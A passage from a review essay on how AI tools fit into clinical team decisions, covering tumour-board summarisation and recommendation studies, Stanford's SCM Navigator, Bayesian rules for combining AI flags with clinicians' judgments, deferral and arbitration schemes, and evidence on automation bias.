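Yang and colleagues couldn't test this properly because none of the three American hospitals they studied would let them show predictions about real candidates. They instead presented invented patients at meetings in two hospitals and interviewed 17 clinicians across all three. Nobody objected to having a prediction on the slides. But each presentation ended in a long silence because the clinicians didn't feel able to decide about someone they had never met. When they saw the same survival estimate, some thought the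 pump would be futile and others wanted to implant it immediately.

One of the hospitals had already tried something similar. For a year, a nurse practitioner typed each patient's data into a published risk model and showed the result at the meeting. The team stopped when two journal articles reported that the model's predicted risks were badly wrong. Automatic slides would have saved the typing, but they wouldn't have made the predictions more accurate.

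The slides might also have changed who could influence the decision. Nurse practitioners and social workers often doubted that the physicians considered their views, and some had gradually withdrawn from the discussions. They welcomed the slide generator as a way to put facts in front of everyone. But at another hospital, staff sat by rank and most were too far from the screen to read it.

Zhu and colleagues later cited the principle that AI should fit into existing work to support their own copilot, although the copilot serves one clinician at a time.

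### Preparing the case

A cancer patient's record can contain thousands of entries from many years, often repeating one another. Kiiskinen and colleagues built a system for Stanford's chest-cancer board that turns such a record into a timeline. Ordinary software first stores the notes, tests and prescriptions with links between them. A language model then works through the record in pieces and merges repeated mentions of the same event into one timeline entry. It dates the entry to when the event happened, which may be years before a doctor wrote about it. Each timeline entry links back to the original note, so clinicians can check it.

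The researchers tested the system on 15 items of information for each of 1,180 patients. It got 96.4% of the 17,700 items right and did better than a program that searched the record for relevant passages. The other 637 items were at least partly wrong, or about one for every two patients. Some of the 15 items, such as sex and date of birth, are easy to extract, so errors were probably more common in harder ones, such as earlier treatment.

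Automatic preparation took about 2.2 minutes in a test on 30 more patients, though clinicians would still need time to check the result. Stanford's board already routinely uses summaries from an earlier, less automated language-model system. Preparation therefore seems to be the furthest along of the three uses.

Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator divides the work among agents, which are language-model programs with separate tasks such as summarising the patient's history or finding clinical trials. A coordinating program selects the agents each case needs. Clinicians question the agents in a Microsoft Teams chat, and Microsoft describes group chats that include several human experts as well as the agents. If a clinician asks an agent about an old scan, the surgeon could therefore see the answer too. This satisfies the first part of the working definition, although nothing requires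 the surgeon to respond.

Blondeel and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, tested only the agent that writes the patient's history. For 71 patients, they compared the agent's summary of the records with the one clinicians had presented to a tumour board. The agent fully captured 84% of the most important facts in the clinicians' summaries, or 94% if partial matches count. With a generic instruction instead of one written for tumour boards, it captured only 66%. Its mistakes included putting events in the wrong order, combining facts into claims the record didn't support, and leaving facts out.

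A language model also did the scoring. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether the evidence supported a fact, but only 60% of the time on exactly how important a fact was. Blondeel and colleagues conclude that the agent matched the quality of current summaries. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because it used the clinicians' summaries as the answer key and so gave the agent no credit for finding something important that the clinician had left out.

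The evidence from Microsoft's hospital partners is still preliminary. *Stanford taps Microsoft to streamline cancer case prep* (Becker's Hospital Review, May 2025) reported that Stanford's data scientists and developers were piloting Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. Microsoft's *Stanford Medicine Tumor Board Use Case* page also lists work at Oxford University Hospitals. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* describes an exploratory test at Mayo Clinic that used old records in a separate environment under the clinic's control. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* calls the orchestrator an "integration prototype" because the public evaluations are so early.

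### Proposing a treatment

Writing a good summary is easier for a language model than recommending a treatment. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* used data from at least four medical institutions and about 13,000 judgments by medical oncologists. Their average ratings out of 5 ranged from 3.57 to 4.59 for summaries, depending on the institution, and from 2.0 to 3.6 for recommendations. A summary mainly has to be faithful to the record, while a recommendation also requires judging which facts should decide the treatment.

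Small studies can give a much more favourable impression. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* compared two models with a head-and-neck tumour board on 25 invented cases. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board on 21 and Llama 3 on 23. A difference of two cases is weak evidence that either model is better, and with so few cases, ChatGPT-4o's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Invented cases may also be tidier than real ones.

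Li, Ge and colleagues used their recorded meetings for a harder test with two tasks. In one, a model had to answer a question that a specialist had faced during the discussion. In the other, it received the case summary and slides and had to write out the whole meeting, including the board's conclusion. A separate language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched what the specialists had said or decided.

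The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored only 2.78 for its conclusions on 184 test cases. The test also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the low score isn't due to outdated models. Training one small model on 366 of the recorded cases raised its score from 1.58 to 1.86, which is still far below the best model's score.

The models' mistakes were easier to identify in the single questions. Nine models answered 4,844 questions, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43. Depending on the model, between 5.6% and 43.5% of answers contained a critical error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made unsupported claims in 11.8% of its answers overall, but in 31.5% of its answers about suitable clinical trials. This weakness matters because a patient who has run out of standard treatments may depend on a trial suggestion.

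These automatic scores need some caution because nobody has yet compared them with clinicians' ratings of the models' answers, although three physicians checked 15 of the cases and found the summaries and conclusions faithful to the recordings. Automatic scoring may be more reliable for recommendations than for summaries. In the multi-institution study, its correlation with clinicians' ratings was about 0.6 for recommendations and 0.2 for parts of the summary task.

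Models that wrote longer discussions tended to come closer to the boards' conclusions. Li, Ge and colleagues take this as support for extended discussion between simulated specialists. But stronger models may write more, and a longer conclusion is more likely to include something the board recommended.

### Simulated teams and AI mediators

Research papers often use "collaborative" both for models that simulate a whole tumour board in text and for tools that give material to a real team, such as Microsoft's patient-history agent. The simulated boards require no discussion between clinicians.

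In some simulations, a separate agent plays each specialist. *TumorBoard* (2026) describes a design for brain tumours in which one agent compares scans, another interprets genetic findings and a third looks up guidelines. A planning agent then ranks the treatments. The agents can add conclusions to a shared file but can't alter the original evidence, which should make it easier to trace a mistake to its source.

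*Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to avoid consulting every simulated specialist about every patient. The software scores each specialist's relevance based on the evidence so far, calls only the high scorers, and scores all the specialists again when new results arrive. On reconstructed published cases, this reduced the average number of simulated specialists from 17 to 3 without an apparent loss of quality.

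They also tested the system on 200 real cases from hospital team meetings. Three clinicians checked the results and judged the diagnosis correct in 183 cases (91.5%). Naming a disease is a different task from choosing a treatment, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the much weaker tumour board results. Two specialists can agree that a patient has lung cancer and still disagree about whether to operate.

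A simulated second opinion is also less independent than a human one. If the same language model plays both the radiologist and the oncologist, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* by using separately trained models for electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound. A language model combines their findings, and the system passes the case to a clinician if its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold.

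The uncertainty score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

Uncertainty = (confidence gap + disagreement + incoherence) ÷ 3

The confidence gap is 1 minus the highest confidence reported by any specialist model. Disagreement measures how much the models' findings differ in meaning, and incoherence measures how poorly the steps of the final reasoning fit together. If the electrocardiogram model is 95% confident, the ultrasound model is 40% confident, disagreement is 0.30 and incoherence is 0.10, the score is (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.15. The score would be the same if both models were 95% confident, because the confidence gap uses only the highest confidence. A hospital might want to change the formula, since an uncertain ultrasound reading can be a good reason to ask a cardiologist.

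The system did better than rival programs on three heart-disease tasks. For sorting patients by risk, its area under the curve was 0.866, compared with 0.823 for the closest competitor. That comparison left out the clinician, so it doesn't show how well the system and clinician work together.

Chung and colleagues propose an AI mediator that serves everyone involved in a decision, including the patient. They illustrate it with Alex, a fictional 16-year-old with kidney disease whose doctor prescribes a low-salt diet. Alex wants to eat with his friends, his parent wants him to follow the rules, and the doctor wants to protect his kidneys. They don't discuss these differences at the appointment, and Alex soon stops following the diet.

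The mediator would help Alex log his meals and note when the diet was hardest to follow. Before the next appointment, it would turn these notes into a summary that Alex, his parent and the doctor could see. It could also project his blood pressure under a strict diet and a more relaxed one, so they could discuss a compromise. The doctor would still make the final decisions about treatment.

This would go further than Stanford's flag, which starts a conversation but doesn't take part in it. It could also cause new trouble, for example if a teenager felt that the meal log was reporting on him to his parent. Chung and colleagues ask whether a mediator would ease tensions or worsen them. They had a kidney specialist and a dietitian check that the story was realistic, but they haven't tested the mediator with patients or clinicians.

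Clinicians' part in evaluating these systems has varied widely:

| System | Relation to the real team | What clinicians did in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-pump slides | Helps it | Discussed invented patients at meetings and in interviews |
| Microsoft's patient-history agent | Helps it | Medically trained annotators checked the scoring |
| Models in the recorded-meeting test | Simulate it | Three physicians checked the reference cases |
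| Agents that join by relevance | Simulate it | Three clinicians rated the conclusions |
| AI mediator | Would join it | Two professionals checked the fictional case |

Only the heart-pump slides reached a meeting of the team they were meant for, and even then the patients were invented.

### SCM Navigator: a suggestion that a physician accepts or declines

Stanford's SCM Navigator gives a language model the much narrower task of finding patients on the surgery schedule who could benefit from surgical co-management (SCM). In SCM, hospitalists, who specialise in the care of hospital patients, look after surgical patients together with the surgeons. This helps patients who also have conditions such as heart failure or diabetes.

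*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to compare the anaesthetist's notes and the medication list with written criteria on the day before surgery. The model labels the patient "Affirmative", "Maybe" or "Negative" and gives a reason. A hospitalist sees the label in the EHR, decides whether to share the patient's care and can record that decision as yes or no.

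The tool reviewed 6,193 operations between September 2025 and February 2026. Fourteen of the 16 eligible physicians took part, and they recorded an answer for 1,077 cases:

| Label | All cases | Cases with an answer | Physician said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 |

The tool flagged 487 patients. The physicians wanted to share the care of 284 of them and declined the other 203, so its precision was 58%. They wanted to share the care of 303 patients in total, so its recall was 94%. Wang, Keyes and colleagues also report 163 false alarms, a count that leaves out patients labeled "Maybe".

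The reported recall is probably an overestimate. Physicians answered for 30% of the "Affirmative" cases but only 13% of the "Negative" ones, which include the patients the tool missed. If the unanswered cases were like the answered ones with the same label, the tool missed about 150 patients in all, and its recall was about 86%. The physicians also saw the label before answering, so automation bias may have increased their agreement with it.

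Few of the known errors came from the language model misreading the notes. Of the 19 patients it missed, 7 had a problem that the criteria didn't cover, such as active substance use, and only 2 clearly met the criteria according to their notes. The most common reason for declining a flagged patient was that the case wasn't complex enough. Others were declined because they were going to intensive care, where these hospitalists don't work.

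SCM Navigator isn't quite a shared coordination tool, because one hospitalist can make the decision without discussing it with the surgeon. But if the hospitalist says yes, a second team joins the patient's care. The study doesn't show whether patients did better as a result.

### When the board may be wrong

Most studies in this field score a language model by how often it agrees with clinicians, which treats the clinicians' decision as the right answer. If a tumour board chose the best treatment for 90 of 100 patients, a program that always chose the best treatment would score 90%, while one that copied the board's decisions, including the 10 mistakes, would score 100%.

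Three of the researchers developing SCM Navigator reviewed 232 past cases and discussed each disagreement until they agreed on an answer. Judged by these answers, the physicians on duty had missed nearly half of the eligible patients. The language model that Stanford later put into use found 91% of them. If the researchers had used the physicians' original decisions as the standard, many of the model's correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

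A panel of reviewers is therefore a better standard than a single routine decision, but it isn't neutral either. The reviewers belonged to the team that developed the tool, and the model followed that team's written criteria, so a hospitalist with a different idea of which patients need help might have disagreed with both.

Another remedy is to investigate the disagreements. Wang, Keyes and colleagues reviewed 30 flagged patients whom a physician had declined as not complex enough. Hospitalists later became involved with 15 of them, and the physician had overlooked a qualifying condition in 6 of those. Of the 15 patients whom hospitalists never saw, another 6 clearly met the criteria.

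A tumour board could use software for the same kind of check after a meeting. If the program's proposal differed from the board's recommendation, a specialist could review the case before treatment started. The head-and-neck study came close to this when it asked four board members whether the models' answers could have changed their original recommendation. Evidence from real patients seems to be lacking.

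Such a check can't find mistakes that the board and the program share. To estimate how common those are, reviewers would also need a random sample of cases where the two agreed. Reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the program, since that might affect their opinion of it.

Agreement with a board is still useful for finding bad models. Specialists may be wrong about which of two reasonable drugs is better, but they are much less likely to be wrong about whether the patient has already had radiation. If a model contradicts the board on a fact like that, the model is probably wrong.

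A board may also have information that the model never received. A surgeon told Yang and colleagues that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a healthier, less motivated one, and that factors like this are hard to capture in data. If a model disagrees with the board because it lacks this information, its recommendation could be worse for the patient even if it follows logically from the data it had.

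Patients' outcomes would be the best standard, but each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody finds out how the rejected one would have worked. A trial could randomly assign cases to go to the board with or without the AI material and compare how the patients do, but for cancer this could take years. A trial of case summaries could produce results sooner by counting how often the board postpones a decision because a test result or an old treatment record is missing.

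## How to combine a prediction with several clinicians' judgments

A team that receives an AI output has to decide how much to change its own opinion in response. A combination rule is a stated procedure for turning the output and one or more human judgments into a single decision. Breast-screening programmes have such rules, but wards mostly leave this to the people involved. Stanford's huddle form, for instance, collects the nurse's concerns and the physician's explanation, and the two clinicians decide for themselves how to weigh these against the prediction.

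### A flag and a nurse's opinion, in odds

Suppose 50 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. A model with the 20% precision and 20% recall that Stanford measured would flag 50 patients, and 10 of them would deteriorate.

Odds are the number of patients who deteriorate divided by the number who don't. Before anyone looks at the flag, the odds for each patient are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The model flags 20% of the patients who deteriorate (10 of 50) and 4.2% of those who stay well (40 of 950). Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which measures how strongly the flag points towards deterioration. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

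1/19 × 4.75 = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 mean that one patient deteriorates for every four who don't, which is a risk of 20%. This risk equals the precision, but working in odds makes it easy to add a second piece of evidence.

Now suppose that a nurse who doesn't know about the flag worries about 60% of the patients who will deteriorate and 20% of those who won't. Her worry has a likelihood ratio of 3 (60% / 20%), and her lack of worry has a ratio of 0.5 (40% / 80%). If she is worried about a flagged patient, the odds rise to 0.75 and the risk to 43%. If she isn't, the odds fall to 0.125 and the risk to 11%.

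| | Deteriorate | Stay well | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, nurse worried | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Flag, nurse not worried | 4 | 32 | 11% |
| No flag, nurse worried | 24 | 182 | 12% |
| No flag, nurse not worried | 16 | 728 | 2% |

Unflagged patients whose nurse is worried (the third row) are in about as much danger as flagged patients whose nurse isn't. Almost half of the patients who deteriorate are in the third row, and a hospital that holds huddles only after a flag would discuss none of them. Discussing everyone in that row would take 206 huddles, so the hospital might prefer to ask for a quick second look instead.

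All of this depends on the nurse forming her opinion separately. If she worries about patients only because she has seen the flag, she will be equally worried about all 50 flagged patients, including the 40 who stay well. Her worry then has a ratio of 1 among flagged patients, so the risk stays at 20%. A physician who counts the flag and the nurse's worry as two separate warnings might put the risk at 43%, more than double the true figure.

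Most real cases are probably somewhere in between, since the nurse and the model may both react to the same fast breathing. If she worries about 7 of the 10 flagged patients who deteriorate and 20 of the 40 who don't, the ratio is 1.4 and the risk is 26%. The safe formula is therefore:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the flag × ratio for the worry among flagged patients

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out how this kind of double counting affects decisions. They focus on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human already knows. In their model, people who ignore the overlap still gain from AI advice when the overlap is small. When it is moderate, only a strong AI improves their decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. When it is large, it is always better to let either the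 human or the AI decide alone. These are mathematical results about an idealised decision-maker, so a hospital can't use them to find out how much overlap its own model has.

Overlap also differs between members of a team. CONCERN computes its score largely from nurses' charting, so the nurse who did the charting may learn very little from a red icon, while a physician who hasn't read her notes can learn a lot.

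### One clinician decides after seeing the advice

For alerts and most scan software, the usual rule is that the clinician takes the prediction as advice and makes the decision. The clinician can use information that nobody has entered in the record, and everyone knows who is responsible. But the clinician has to weigh the advice mentally.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe the possible mistakes with a formula:

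log(odds after advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the advice) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who weighs everything correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they already knew. If b is smaller than d, the clinician gives the advice too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, the clinician gives it too much weight, which is automation bias.

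If a physician puts a patient's risk at 10% before seeing a flag with a ratio of 4.75, the correct new estimate is 35%, provided the flag doesn't rely on evidence the physician has already used. With b at 0.5 the estimate would be 19%, and with b at 1.5 it would be 53%.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The AI was trained only on X-rays. Because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged the readings by how closely they agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

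The AI alone had an area under the curve of 0.85 and did better than 78% of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their average performance. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong, who were usually right.

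Double counting can explain the harm, because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, and treating their impressions as separate evidence can push an estimate too far. Automation neglect can't explain it, because a radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model that included both mistakes fitted the data best. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports a separate experiment and re-analyses their data, also finds that people put too little weight on AI advice.

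The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. So neither a short introduction nor a moderate reward seems enough to correct these errors.

### Averages and votes

A hospital can also combine the judgments by formula. The simplest is an average, possibly with more weight for whoever has been more accurate:

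combined risk = (weight₁ × estimate₁) + (weight₂ × estimate₂) + …, with weights that add up to 1

Averaging cancels out some random error and limits the effect of one wild estimate, but it handles separate evidence badly. In the example, the flag alone implies a risk of 20%, and the nurse's worry alone implies 14%. Their average is 17%, so including her worry lowers the estimate when it should raise it to 43%. If the team moves patients to closer monitoring at a risk of 30%, it would not move this patient based on the average.

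Multiplying the two odds and dividing by the odds for an ordinary patient gives the right answer here:

0.25 × 0.158 ÷ 0.053 = 0.75

This goes wrong in the opposite direction when the nurse and the model rely on the same signs. A hospital with enough past cases can avoid both problems by using them to estimate the weights. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a logistic regression on the AI's prediction and the estimate each radiologist had made without it. The combination had an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. That gain is modest, but there was no average gain when radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment themselves.

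To fit such weights, the hospital needs records of what its clinicians thought before they saw the prediction. It must also update the weights when it changes the model.

When people propose diagnoses instead of probabilities, they can vote. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter alone.

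Zöller and colleagues (2025) tested pooled diagnoses on more than 2,100 written cases, using over 40,000 diagnoses and five language models. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than physicians or models alone. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to AI making different mistakes from humans. If so, adding a model to a group of physicians would help more than adding another physician with the same training.

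The researchers collected separate diagnoses and combined them with a statistical rule. The members of these groups never conferred, although both articles describe humans and AI as partners. The result is good evidence for pooling opinions, but it doesn't show whether the same physicians would have done as well after discussing the case.

### Letting the model decide some cases

Deferral gives each case to whoever is likely to handle it better. Agarwal and colleagues compare three options for every case: the radiologist alone, the radiologist with AI advice, and the AI alone. The best option is the one with the lowest total cost:

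total cost = (cost of a missed disease × expected error) + cost of the clinician's time

In an invented example, a missed disease costs $500 and a radiologist's reading costs $10. On a clear X-ray, the AI's expected error is 0.01 and the radiologist's is 0.005. The expected cost is $5 for the AI (0.01 × $500) and $12.50 for the radiologist (0.005 × $500 + $10), so the AI should decide. On an ambiguous X-ray, the expected errors rise to 0.10 and 0.05 and the expected costs to $50 and $35, so the radiologist should decide.

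A radiologist who weighed evidence perfectly would always do at least as well with the AI's advice as without it. Agarwal and colleagues found that real radiologists didn't weigh it perfectly, so most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They also found that many more cases would suit a radiologist assisted by AI if radiologists combined the information correctly, which is an argument for training them to do so.

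Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since proposed separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. MASAI used a more limited form, in which the software determined only how many radiologists read each scan.

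Deferral saves the most work of these rules, but nobody sees the AI's mistakes on the cases left to it. It also requires a group of cases in which the model is reliably good enough, and there may be no such group for a deterioration model. In the example, 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate have no flag, so a ward that left unflagged patients to the model would stop watching most of the patients who need watching.

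A related idea leaves every decision with the human but shows the advice only when it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) derives a rule that shows the advice if the expected reduction in the person's errors exceeds a threshold. In two user studies, people could do better when the rule chose when to show advice than when they chose for themselves, although the advantage varied between tasks. They may also have followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. The studies don't appear to have been clinical, but this pattern would be a problem for hospital alerts, which appear without being requested.

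### Arbitration after a disagreement

The arbitration used in breast screening can serve as a general combination rule. It limits the extra work to cases where two separate judgments differ, and so at least one must be wrong.

The weakness is that nobody reviews a mistake that both sides make. Suppose a radiologist and a program are each wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and an arbitrator is wrong in a tenth of the cases that reach him or her. The result depends on how far the mistakes coincide:

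| | Separate mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so no review | 1 | 5 |
| Disagreements that go to arbitration | 18 | 10 |
| Arbitrator wrong | 1.8 | 1 |
| Total errors per 100 cases | 2.8 | 6 |

The arrangement with more errors has fewer disagreements and costs less to run, so a manager who looked only at the agreement rate would pick the wrong one. Errors can also rise over time as disagreements fall if radiologists start adjusting their readings to match the program.

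### Combinations compared with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, medical and non-medical, from 2020 to 2023. Each had measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which counts in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
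|---|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where humans were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, but a person using AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Which comparison matters depends on whether a hospital can let software decide by itself. If it can't, for legal or safety reasons, the relevant comparison is with humans alone, and that favours using AI.

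The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the data well. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the help of an AI that was 73% accurate. With an equally accurate AI for spotting fake hotel reviews, people improved from 55% to 69%, but they would have reached 73% by accepting every answer.

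In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The finding therefore applies mostly to the first rule in this section, in which one person decides after seeing advice. Only three experiments divided the task between human and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but not statistically significant.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants received feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together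 did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (0.3), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Ward clinicians usually work without such feedback, because they rarely find out whether a flag was right.

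Studies limited to healthcare have had similar results. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026), they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians using a language model didn't always outperform the model alone. Documentation quality improved with a model's help, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

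### Automation bias

Automation bias is easiest to study with advice known to be wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong if the evidence was in front of them.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded in the same way.

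In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Gave drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
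| Gave drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

Following the advice also made its errors harder to see. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated for comparison. A shortage of untreated patients can't explain the second result, though, because there the average physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and around 13 of them would have recovered anyway.

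The task was much simpler than medicine. The physicians had no history, examination or test results to compare with the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues recruited them through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. No group saw labels from another source. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public when the labels weren't described as coming from AI, so physicians may trust labels whatever their source.

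*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of automation bias in a more realistic task, with 44 physicians who had been trained to use AI. Half received correct advice from a language model, and half received advice that contained some errors. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because every physician received advice, the trial measured how much worse accuracy was with flawed advice than with correct advice. Some physicians who received flawed advice might have made the same mistakes without any.

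These results seem to contradict the radiology experiment, in which people gave AI too little weight. The results likely differ because the radiologists had an X-ray and years of practice in reading it, whereas the physicians treating an invented disease had only a label. People may rely on AI more when they have less information and experience of their own. If so, the clinician who knows a patient least is the most likely to rely on it too much, and on a ward that could be the doctor covering at night.

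Automation bias is hard to recognise outside an experiment. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software for detecting lung clots. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. The rate may have fallen because they learned that the software was usually right, or because they checked its reports less carefully.

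Follow-up scans give limited evidence about who was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can dissolve a clot within 30 days, and patients who have a second scan may not be typical.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

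Having clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI output is an obvious protection against automation bias. It also keeps the nurse's worry separate from the flag, which the calculation in odds requires. But according to Qian's summary, Liu and colleagues found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI output alongside their own assessment, outperformed sequential hand-off.

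Liu and colleagues compared how well clinicians and AI performed together, whereas the case for judging before seeing the AI's output is about how much a clinician's opinion adds to the other evidence. Seeing the software's mark from the start may improve a radiologist's reading by helping her find a tumour she would have missed. But her opinion is then no longer separate from the software's, and a colleague who treats the two as independent evidence will be too confident.

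The software may also be the one to go first in a sequential hand-off. The clinician then sees its result before forming an opinion, so the sequence doesn't keep the clinician's judgment independent. Qian doesn't specify who went first or how large the advantage was. Unless the studies assigned the order at random, simultaneous review may have been more common in tasks where AI helps regardless of the order.

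The radiology experiment gives more direct evidence about order. In one part, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then read the same ones again with it. In the other parts, the order of conditions varied. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that order affected diagnostic quality, so committing to an opinion first did no noticeable harm but also didn't fix the errors in weighing advice. However, the radiologists read all 50 cases before rereading any with AI, and a clinician who sees the advice seconds after answering might behave differently.

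Asking clinicians to judge before they see the AI's output is most useful when the hospital then uses that first judgment. Berger and colleagues note good evidence that combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical rule gives better results than either alone. It is much less clear under what conditions people achieve this by working with the AI's output themselves. If a hospital asks for a first opinion and then lets the same clinician overwrite it, it loses the independent judgment.

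Independent judgments are hard to collect on a ward because the flag is usually what makes anyone think about the patient. A message asking "How worried are you about this patient?" would reveal the flag if it were sent only for flagged patients. To avoid this, the hospital could ask nurses for a quick rating of every patient once a shift, or send the question about some unflagged patients too. For a patient who may need intensive care within minutes, the hospital should show clinicians everything at once, even though their judgments will no longer be independent.

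A trial could randomly assign the same kinds of cases to compare three procedures: giving clinicians advice from the start, giving it after they form a first opinion, and using a formula to combine their first opinion with the prediction. The trial should measure accuracy, time, and how often advice led clinicians to change a correct opinion to a wrong one.

### From one clinician to a team

Most of this evidence comes from people who decided alone. In a team, each other's rank and the wish to agree also influence members' judgments.

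| Evidence | Who decided | Could rank or conformity play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Mostly a person with AI advice | Rarely, if at all |
| Liu and colleagues, in Qian | Clinicians with AI | Unclear |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Single radiologists | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | Single physicians | No |
| Trial of flawed language-model advice | Single physicians | No |
| Zöller and colleagues, in ScienceBlog | Groups whose members didn't confer | No |

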